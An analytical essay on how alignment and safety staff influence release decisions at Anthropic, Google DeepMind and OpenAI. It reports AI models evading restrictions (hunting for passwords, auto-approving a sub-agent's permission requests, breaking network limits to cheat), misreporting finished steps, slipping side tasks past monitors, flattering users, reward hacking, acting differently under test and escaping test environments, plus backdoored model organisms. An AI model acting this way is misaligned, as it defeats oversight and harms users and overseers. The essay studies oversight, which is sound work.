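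One critic of Xu's argument had spent tens of hours learning about both companies and trying to influence them. He thought DeepMind had too many people and moving parts for a few worried employees to change how it made decisions. By default, he argued, any large organisation follows its incentives, whatever its official procedures. He didn't think Anthropic's safety culture was good enough either, but he thought it might become so because enough of its leaders and staff were worried too. He also thought the world would be better with at least one such company. He would reconsider if somebody at DeepMind convinced him that they understood how little official procedures can affect decisions and still thought the company could change, though he recognised that confidentiality might prevent this.

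Another reader replied that alignment research is valuable wherever people do it, and that a few more researchers at DeepMind would not worsen the race between companies. The critic agreed that the research might be fine, but he had been asking where a person could do most to improve the company itself.

The two sides are partly judging different kinds of influence. The critic cares whether a company would stop, or campaign for a worldwide halt, when its models became too dangerous. By that standard, a slightly better safety culture is worth little if the company would still go ahead. Nothing in Shah's account suggests that his team could make Google stop against Pichai's wishes. But his account supports Xu if the aim is to get a monitor or a restriction on AI agents into the systems of a company that may build the most powerful models. DeepMind has slowly adopted such measures, and an extra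 engineer who can get one adopted is worth more there than at Anthropic, where many colleagues would already be trying.

Shah said that DeepMind was hiring far fewer safety staff than Anthropic or OpenAI, so an applicant might displace someone almost as good. He thinks company safety teams are probably the biggest influence on what developers do, at a technical level, to make AI systems safe. That was his argument for joining, and it didn't depend on which company was best.

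Nanda wants every frontier AI company, including the careless ones, to have an excellent safety team, but he doesn't advise most people to join a careless company. He would send people who already know how to get things done in a large organisation, can work calmly with colleagues they disagree with about important things, and think independently. Nanda finds it a bit hard to hold views very different from those of the people around him, and he said that people who are no better at this than he is probably shouldn't go.

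## Anthropic's internal reviews before release

At Google DeepMind, Rohin Shah's advice on a launch goes through his manager, and Google's framework doesn't require the people who receive that advice to follow it. Anthropic has put more of the process in writing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, began as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since October 2024, the policy has required the company to ask its own staff to criticise the safety case for its models. This is the most formal kind of pre-release consultation, and it produces more documents than a conversation with an executive.

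### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out the procedure that applied until February 2026. It defined capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needed stronger safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical degree make a biological weapon. Another was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the normal level and ASL-3 was stricter.

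Anthropic had to fully assess a model if it was notably more capable than the last model it had fully assessed. Staff had to work out how somebody might use the model to cause a catastrophe, test a version without its safety training, and try as hard to get dangerous help from it as a realistic attacker would. They then wrote a Capability Report, in which they argued that the model was far enough below the thresholds and made recommendations about deployment. If they could not make that argument, Anthropic had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and show in a Safeguards Report that the stronger protections were good enough.

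Both reports went to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two made the decision. Before going ahead, they had to send the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about changes to the policy.

The policy didn't say which team had to write the reports. Anthropic promised to ask "internal teams with visibility into the relevant activities" for feedback, but the policy didn't name those teams. The main purpose of their feedback was to improve later assessments, and it would inform the decision at hand only in some circumstances. On high-stakes issues, the two decision makers would "likely" ask for feedback before deciding. This wording meant they could decide first and get the feedback afterwards, as long as the board received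 it before the release.

A team that disagreed had no veto, but it could put its objections in writing for the board and the trust to see. Employees could anonymously report suspected violations of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer could go to the board. Anthropic also promised to protect people who made reports, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public, as OpenAI's old exit agreements could have done. These protections are most useful when somebody has broken a rule. A reviewer who thinks a model is too dangerous even though everyone followed the procedure can only try to persuade the two people in charge.

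Anthropic also polices its own compliance. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, according to Anthropic (2026), the company's history of the policy. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the short interval had led to rushed work. The change may well have been sensible, but it also shows that the company can extend its own deadlines after missing one.

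### What version 3.0 changed

Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to withdraw a model or delete its weights if the model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not provide, even by interim measures. Anthropic also promised to pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. A footnote allowed the company to lower these requirements if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

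Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general pledge for much the same reason given in the footnote. Anthropic argued that if one careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

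Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, and Anthropic has to match them before continuing. Version 3.1, published in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. An alignment team can ask the company's leaders to pause, but outside those two situations it can no longer cite a rule that requires them to.

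This matters for internal influence because the old policy settled in advance part of what a reviewer now has to argue. Under that policy, if a reviewer showed that Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold, certain consequences were supposed to follow, however inconvenient. Now Anthropic has to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and the reviewer has to win that broader argument, usually when the company has most to gain from a release.

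Other changes help reviewers. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger from its models, including from misalignment. Subject experts write it, and separate internal reviewers look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the reviewers' comments before approving the report. Ordinary staff can read the unredacted final version, whereas the old policy promised most of them only summaries. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it.

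In other cases, the board and the trust learn of the decision only after the two executives have approved the report. Anthropic doesn't write a Risk Report for every release, although it must publish a discussion of any new public model that is significantly more capable than those in the last report. Its other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these goals are not hard commitments, though Anthropic said that failing to meet them would "reflect poorly" on the company.

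The new version probably raises the chance that the decision-makers hear the team (*h* in the earlier sum). Its effect on the chance that they then decide differently (*c*) is less certain.

### The team that looks for holes

The Alignment Stress-Testing team, which Evan Hubinger started with two colleagues in early 2024, does much of the internal reviewing. Its task is to find out whether Anthropic's alignment plans would fail and, if so, to prove it to the company. The team was meant to assess whether the tests for the capability thresholds, and the commitments attached to them, would be enough, not to run the tests itself.

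Hubinger called his team a "second line of defense" in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk he gave after the policy began to require internal review. The first line is the people who run the evaluations and build the safeguards. His team then looks for holes in their capability and safeguards reports and gives its opinion on what might go wrong. He also invited anyone with concerns about Anthropic's safety practices to bring them to him.

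Hubinger's team also does research, mostly on what it calls model organisms. These are models deliberately built to misbehave so that the team can study them, much as biologists give mice a disease to study it. In its best-known experiment, the team trained models to insert security flaws into code when the prompt stated that it was the following year. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behavior.

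Hubinger gave two uses for such models. If Anthropic one day has a good argument that a powerful model is safe, the team can test the argument on models it knows to be unsafe. If nobody can find a good argument, the same models may help persuade people that the danger is real and that it's worth pausing. The second use is a direct attempt at internal influence. It is promising because Shah's surveys at DeepMind suggested that AI researchers change their minds about risk when they see what models can do, and a model organism lets them see a failure before it happens by accident.

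The team's weakness is that its members work for the company they criticise. Version 3.0 requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff, a standard no internal team could meet. Team members know much more than an outsider would, but they also have managers, friends and careers at the company, and value drift begins with those ties.

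### Two reports on sabotage

The fullest public example of the team's reviewing is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk very low but not completely negligible. They were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught.

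Hubinger and Daniel Ziegler wrote the Stress-Testing team's review, and METR wrote another. Samuel Bowman said in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the internal team had access to the same information as the safety case's writers, checked the facts and analyzed many of the results itself. Both groups of reviewers accepted the conclusion about the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The writers largely agreed with the criticisms but published without settling every dispute because they thought the subject was too timely to wait.

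The exercise could not have delayed a release, because Opus 4 was already on sale. Anthropic (2025) explained that its policy did not yet require such a report, so no decision depended on it. But Bowman and colleagues wrote that the drafting and the reviews had led them to substantially revise their account of the threats. The work had also supported changes to training that aimed to make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor and more faithful to what the model was doing.

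This is among the better evidence that the reviews changed something. Customers pay mainly for the answer, so a company without alignment staff would have had less reason to protect the reasoning. However, the paper credits the drafting process and both review teams jointly. Its authors were also on Anthropic's safety staff, and may have wanted the change before anyone reviewed their work.

The next report mattered more because, by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company was struggling to show that its models could not replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. It had promised to write sabotage reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published the Opus 4.6 report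 shortly after the launch.

The Stress-Testing team reviewed the report, and Anthropic shared a draft of that review with METR (2026), along with answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's main disagreement was about how well Anthropic's alignment tests would detect a problem. A model may behave better than usual when its input looks like a test, so good results can be falsely reassuring. Anthropic later revised the report. The review therefore improved the published argument, but there is no sign that it changed the model or delayed its release.

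### Twenty-four hours with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, did get an alignment review before people throughout the company could use it. Its system card, published in April 2026, describes the review in some detail. Anthropic had previously let employees use a new model as soon as routine tests during training suggested it was ready. But early in training, Mythos Preview looked much more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic worried that a misaligned model might damage the company's systems from inside, so it held the model back for 24 hours.

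Only a small group could use the model during that time, and nobody could run it in tools such as Claude Code, where it writes and runs software by itself. Staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen sets of tests. They watched how the model handled a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers and checked whether it would deliberately underperform on tests for dangerous abilities. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights. The staff also tested a version in which they had suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, some weeks before METR published its criticism on that point.

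The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model had refused to steal its weights even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not. Research leaders read the recommendation and opened the model to wider internal use on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect.

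Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour only later, when it monitored the model's work for its employees. In rare cases the model tried to get around restrictions that stopped it from finishing a task, for example by searching for passwords it had not been given. One earlier version started a second agent and wrote a script that automatically approved that agent's requests for permission. In about one training episode in 10,000, the model had broken through network restrictions and downloaded data that helped it cheat.

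Anthropic openly explained why the review had missed the worst problems. The tests included too few of the long tasks where those problems appeared, and a 24-hour limit encouraged staff to look for blatant failures. Restricting the model to a few people made internal use safer, but they saw a narrower range of situations than the whole company later created. Anthropic plans to repeat the check for later models and to practise it on earlier versions first.

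The review was an advance in how the company consulted its staff. It happened before internal use, which Shah considers more dangerous than public release, and the leaders waited for the answer. But a one-day delay matters little to a company, and the reviewers told the leaders they could go ahead, so the episode is weak evidence of what would have happened if the staff had asked for another month.

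Anthropic did sharply restrict the release of Mythos Preview, but the reason was the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It offered the model only to a small number of partners, who were to use it to strengthen their defences. The company said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. The alignment staff reported that the model behaved exceptionally well on average but could cause more damage when it did misbehave. Anthropic used that finding to warn the partners against leaving the model unmonitored where it could do significant harm, but did not cite the finding as a reason for withholding the model from everyone else.

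Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment has meanwhile risen. In a separate report on Mythos Preview, the company rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous models, and said it would have to work faster on safeguards to keep the risk low. Its August 2026 Risk Report raised the rating from "very low" to "low". The report also mentioned an unreleased model, Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to ship. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that Model 2 might simply be specialised for internal work, so it is not clear evidence that alignment staff stopped a release. He also noted that the trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

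That report also exposed a gap in the safeguards. Anthropic first deployed models with filters to stop them from helping make biological weapons in May 2025. For the next eleven months, the filters did not run on about 133 million conversations between contractors and its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A second line of defence is meant to catch such gaps, but reviewers can examine an argument closely and still miss that the company isn't doing what the argument assumes.

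### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents. An outside company had been testing the models without their usual safeguards against hacking and had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test, where its internet access was intentional.

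Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. During the pauses, engineers built a monitor that could recognise an attempt to escape a test environment, block it and alert a person. By the time of the post, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk training environments remained closed until somebody could check them by hand.

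Outside events prompted these pauses. Anthropic wrote that it had begun its investigation because OpenAI had disclosed that some OpenAI models had escaped from a test. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the first Anthropic incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, and the company began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar's office complains that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests it would ever have found the incidents by itself. That may be too harsh, since Anthropic did examine samples of its test records. But if its staff had been pressing for a full review, the company began one only after OpenAI's disclosure.

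Several earlier decisions did begin inside the company. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to please an imagined reviewer and to earn rewards for honesty by adding excessive caveats, so Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version. In April, it froze all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month. During the freeze, staff flagged over 10% of the environments for faults ranging from broken tasks to opportunities to cheat, and Anthropic put these back into use only after they were fixed.

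That spring the security team also led a company-wide effort to strengthen Anthropic's defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers moved temporarily from capabilities training to safeguards, and the product teams stopped building most new features. The transfer of staff was much larger than any known at OpenAI, but it was temporary. Anthropic expected people to return to their old jobs once their teams had met set targets.

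These decisions took time and money, so they deserve more weight than an approving review. It is harder to say how much credit belongs to alignment staff. Companies also have commercial reasons to stop reward hacking and to strengthen security, which protects their most valuable property from theft. Anthropic mostly describes what "we" noticed and decided, without saying who had to persuade whom.

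A more revealing part of the April freeze concerned a problem that mainly worries alignment researchers. Anthropic had discovered that some training runs were accidentally rewarding or penalising what the model wrote in its private reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. A company that cared only about sales might have left the fault alone, and Anthropic rebuilt the system to make it less likely. But the mistake occurred after the 2025 sabotage report had already supported changes to make models' reasoning easier to monitor, so getting the company to agree had not been enough to protect the reasoning in practice.

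Anthropic suspects that its spring clean-up of training environments prevented worse incidents. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 real environments known to invite cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. None of the released models tested in the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly. This is good evidence that removing faulty environments makes models safer, and it could help alignment staff argue for similar changes. It doesn't show whether Anthropic would have removed the environments without an alignment team.

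Pre-release consultation also failed that summer in a way that more authority for the reviewers would not have fixed, because alignment staff can't warn even receptive executives about a danger the staff haven't found. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside the permitted targets.

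### Influence or prior agreement

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and the company chose which reviews to describe and which sentences to black out. METR is independent, but it based its pilot report (METR, 2025) on internal documents, written answers and interviews that Anthropic provided. Anthropic's accounts are more believable because they include a good deal that embarrasses the company, such as the limits of the 24-hour review. But a company can be candid about its mistakes without revealing who opposed a decision beforehand.

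The alignment team's influence at Anthropic is hard to measure because many of the company's leaders shared the team's views before it existed. The founders had argued about safety with OpenAI's leaders before leaving OpenAI. When OpenAI refused Superalignment's requests for computing power, outsiders could see what the team had wanted and failed to get. At Anthropic, the sabotage reports, the internal reviewers and the executives have mostly agreed. The documents would look much the same whether the reviewers persuaded the executives, everyone started with similar views and read the same evidence, or the reviewers softened objections they expected to be overruled.

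The founders' concern for safety is a better argument for founding a company, or rising to the top of one, than for joining an alignment team. A defender could fairly call it the purest form of internal influence, because people who worry about alignment now run the company. But if the whole team resigned, leaders who shared its worries would presumably try to hire another.

Leaders and staff may also stop agreeing. Anthropic's leaders dropped the general pledge to pause in the same month that they accepted the new 24-hour review. Some alignment staff may have supported both decisions, since it's reasonable to doubt that one company pausing alone would make the world safer. If others objected to dropping the pledge, they didn't change the decision, and the public has not heard their arguments.

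Anthropic did not say in any of these episodes that it had delayed or narrowed a public release because of what its alignment staff found. OpenAI, whose leaders have a worse reputation among safety researchers, did withhold GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Anthropic's reviewers may still have influence, since they may have had no reason to object, or may have fixed problems before anyone set a release date. Anthropic could answer much of this question from its own records. The policy already requires it to send internal feedback to the board and the trust. If it also published, for a few older models, what executives had planned before they read that feedback, outsiders could count how often the executives changed their plans.

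## GPT-4 and GPT-4o: consultation before three OpenAI releases

Disagreements between advisers and executives are easier to find at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Before three of OpenAI's releases between 2022 and 2025, somebody had doubts or wanted more time, and there are accounts of how the executives responded. Most of the people consulted were outside specialists, staff who tested models for dangerous abilities, or designers of the models' behaviour, and few were alignment researchers. But their position was much like an alignment team's before a release, because they could give an opinion and usually couldn't enforce it.

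### GPT-4 and the board shared with Microsoft

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. In between, about 50 outside academics and other experts spent six months trying to make it misbehave, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got it to suggest a new nerve agent. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that, without safeguards, the model gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities, and that it could make some steps of a cyberattack cheaper.

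OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-4 while it worked on the safeguards. In *Our approach to AI safety*, it claimed that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for content that OpenAI doesn't allow.

OpenAI held back its best model for seven months, which is a long time for a company, and it clearly spent some of that time on safety. It is much less clear that anyone's advice caused the delay. OpenAI would have needed part of the time anyway to turn a newly trained model into a product. It hired the outside experts to find faults in the model, not to decide when to release it. Part of Jan Leike's alignment team was working on GPT-4 and probably did some of the safety training, but it is not publicly known whether those researchers also argued for waiting.

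OpenAI's executives were less patient with ChatGPT, which they released in the middle of those seven months. Shivon Zilis, then a member of OpenAI's board, later testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" because the release came without any communication with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She was not a neutral witness, since she was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, works for one of his companies and is the mother of four of his children. If she is right, the executives who had GPT-4 tested for months released what became OpenAI's best-known product without consulting the board, which had the formal power to overrule them.

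GPT-4 also had to pass review by a Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its largest investor. According to Microsoft (2023), the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021, before any regulator required them. They agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. Staff prepared files for the board on the model's risks, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4, and that Microsoft then carried out its own review of each product.

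Daniel Kokotajlo, who was on OpenAI's governance staff and not its alignment team, thought such procedures rarely slowed anything down. In a June 2024 New York Times article, carried by the NZ Herald, he said that Microsoft had begun quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval first. He said the board found out about the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

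Microsoft at first denied this. A spokesman said the tests in India hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor to the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Microsoft later acknowledged that it had tried an early version of GPT-4 in some of the Indian tests before the board reviewed it. Part of the confusion is that the company had been testing chatbots in India for years. It told Semafor in February 2023 that it had started there in late 2020 with "earlier models" (*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*).

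The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing, because it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange answers (summarized in Lokmat Times, 2023). Microsoft went ahead in February 2023. Within days the chatbot told a newspaper columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine, and both companies hurried to reassure the public. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using it for five weeks (Fortune, 2023).

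So the public was already using GPT-4 during the last five weeks of OpenAI's delay, in a product that OpenAI had warned about. OpenAI was to Microsoft roughly what an alignment team is to its own executives. It knew the model better than anyone and gave sensible advice, but Microsoft had a product to launch. The joint board was the only body that might have blocked the launch. If Kokotajlo's account is right, Microsoft bypassed the board and faced no consequences, and other product teams could reasonably have concluded that they could do the same.

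The 2026 trial produced another allegation of this kind. Mira Murati said under oath that Sam Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review, according to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Murati's testimony is stronger evidence than the lawyer's claim, which was one side's argument and not a finding. Her account also illustrates how an executive can avoid any review board's objections by persuading colleagues that the review doesn't apply.

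### One week for GPT-4o

In December 2023 OpenAI wrote down a procedure for deciding whether its most advanced models were safe to release. A new Safety Advisory Group would review reports on dangers such as cyberattacks and nuclear threats, then send them to the executives and the board at the same time. According to Tong's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, the executives would make the decisions but the board could reverse them. GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the first big test of this procedure.

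The preparedness team, not Superalignment, did the testing. Superalignment's leaders resigned in the days after the launch, but neither has said that the GPT-4o tests were the reason.

Much of what is known comes from a Washington Post investigation of July 2024, carried by the Sun Journal. A representative of the preparedness team told the Post that he had spoken to Murati and other leaders in April after realising the schedule would be tight. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, the team rehearsed the tests and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

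The tests took only a week, despite complaints from employees. Three people familiar with the matter said some members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry so OpenAI could keep its launch date. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

OpenAI launched on schedule. Its spokeswoman said the company "didn't cut corners" but recognised the launch had been stressful. She added that OpenAI had at first held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The team's representative thought a week had been enough to complete the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed". He also said this had not been the best way to do it and the team was rethinking its whole approach.

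These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because even the unhappy employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, so a longer test would probably have led to the same decision. They objected to treating a new safety procedure as something to fit in before a fixed date. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, said he had seen a pattern of safety work being rushed to meet a shipping date. Hurrying the test does little harm when everybody expects the model to pass, but it also leads people to expect the same schedule for the next model.

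The fallback plan is the best evidence of internal influence in this episode. The preparedness team persuaded executives to agree on what they would do if the results were bad, before anyone had to admit that a particular model was dangerous. With a tested version ready, OpenAI could have responded to a bad result by releasing a somewhat lower-quality model instead of giving up the launch. An alignment team could copy this approach.

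But the plan helped only if the tests found a problem, and rushed tests are more likely to miss one. It didn't cover what would happen if the advisers looked at the results and said they needed another two weeks. It also seems to have depended on an understanding with particular leaders, and Murati has since left the company.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing and strengthened its new Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee's 90-day review led to recommendations in five areas, and the company was adopting all of them. In September 2024 Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now delay a release over safety concerns until OpenAI had dealt with them.

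This was a real change, because the people who could delay a launch now included some who didn't work for Altman. It is uncertain how much the testers contributed to it. OpenAI announced the committee in late May, after the resignations and weeks before the Post published the testers' complaints. The complaints may have influenced what the committee recommended, but nobody involved has said so.

### The update that flattered its users

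By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On April 24, OpenAI began giving them an updated GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

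OpenAI used automated tests to measure an update's mathematics, coding and conversation. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with some sensitive subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old version. Finally, internal experts spent time talking to the model to see whether it behaved well, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". OpenAI describes these experts as experienced model designers who knew its written rules for how models should behave, and nothing in its account suggests that they were alignment researchers.

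Some testers said the model felt slightly off. Nobody named sycophancy as the problem during this testing, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some testers were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as people becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, but that research wasn't yet part of the launch process.

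The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI says it considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions alone, but decided to launch it because users had responded well. It now calls this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was especially unlikely to catch this fault because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings, so a model that flattered users would do well on both. OpenAI thinks this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

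The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then changed its approval process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, made-up facts and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if nobody could measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. Somebody would have to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

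### Why the number won

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought that OpenAI's biggest mistake had been to let automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. He was right, but the mistake was understandable. An executive can justify a launch by saying that users prefer the new version, which is a definite claim about a large group. A tester who says the model "feels slightly off" is reporting one person's impression, and can't say how bad the problem is, what would fix it or how long that would take. The update also goes out as planned unless somebody intervenes, so it is the tester who has to persuade the others.

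Experience can make this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that vague doubts like these prove justified one time in five. A manager who always ignores them will be right 80% of the time and will gradually conclude that testers worry too much. Yet if a bad release does more than five times as much harm as a delay, the manager should listen every time. For a flattering chatbot, that ratio could be above or below five. For a model that might try to escape human control, it would be enormous, but the manager would still have seen the same run of false alarms.

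Better measurement helps only partly. OpenAI now tests for sycophancy, so testers who worry about it can cite a measurement next time. But early signs of misalignment will often be things nobody has learned to measure, such as an odd phrase in a model's reasoning. Rohin Shah's team at Google DeepMind tries to turn such worries into tests before a launch depends on them, which is probably the best way for advisers without a veto to win arguments. This takes time, which the GPT-4o testers didn't have, and it works only for problems somebody has already thought of.

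Otherwise the person with the doubt needs either the power to stop the launch or quick access to someone who has it. In April 2025, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could delay releases, and a failed safety test could block one. The testers didn't have this power themselves. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about misuse, not the kind of problem that concerned the testers, and OpenAI's account of the decision doesn't mention the committee.

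Giving every tester a veto would probably block too many acceptable updates. If each of ten testers had a one-in-ten chance of disliking an acceptable update, and they judged independently, at least one would object to about 65% of acceptable updates. The company would soon take the veto away, or testers would learn not to use it. A more workable rule would let one or two senior testers postpone an update for a few days while people investigated. An executive would then have to give written reasons for going ahead. A few days' delay to the April update would have done OpenAI little harm, but it would have helped only if somebody had used the time to work out what felt wrong.

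OpenAI's new rules are a partial fix. The company said it would block launches over qualitative doubts, but it didn't say which employees could block them. If the executives who liked the A/B results still make the decision, the testers can still only advise, though they can now point to a public promise and a recent embarrassment.

### Whether failures build influence

A defender of internal influence could accept all this and reply that advisers often gain power by losing an argument. The testers felt that something was off, the executives overruled them, and within a week the testers were proved right in front of millions of people. OpenAI then changed its rules in their favour. On this view, an alignment team should expect to lose some early arguments and should record its warnings.

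The April update partly supports this reply. OpenAI would surely have added a test for sycophancy even if no employee had noticed anything, because the users' complaints were enough. But it probably wouldn't have promised to give hands-on testing more weight, since that promise makes sense only because some testers had raised doubts before the launch. Their warning didn't stop the launch, but it seems to have changed the rules for later releases.

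The two earlier cases support it less well. OpenAI adopted its framework about ten months after the trouble with Bing, and five months later the preparedness team had only a week for its tests. After GPT-4o, OpenAI promised more time and gave an independent committee the power to delay releases. The next failure came from an update that the company had considered fairly minor, and its launch tests didn't cover the fault. Each time, the new rules dealt with a problem that had already occurred, and they depended on the company following them. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems, experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's policies required it to pause development.

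Employees who are proved right also have to still work at the company to gain influence inside it. Kokotajlo told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against AI's risks. He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed, and he resigned in April 2024. Any credibility he gained from later events helped him as a public critic, not as a colleague. The testers of April 2025 were in a better position because OpenAI admitted its mistake within days, when most of them presumably still worked there.

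Learning from failure also requires that people notice the failure quickly and can undo it. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery over a weekend, and OpenAI could still restore the previous model. If a misaligned model hid its aims, colleagues would see no such evidence until it acted, and by then restoring the previous version might not be enough. The alignment team would have to persuade the company the first time, with whatever authority the team had gained from smaller, more visible mistakes.

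## GPT-6.1 Astra: a release withheld in 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, its tool for programmers. On 28 September it confirmed that it had cancelled the release because the model had done badly in the company's own alignment tests. No customer had the model yet, so the decision was not a response to customer complaints. The cancellation is the best recent evidence that people inside a frontier AI company can stop a release on alignment grounds.

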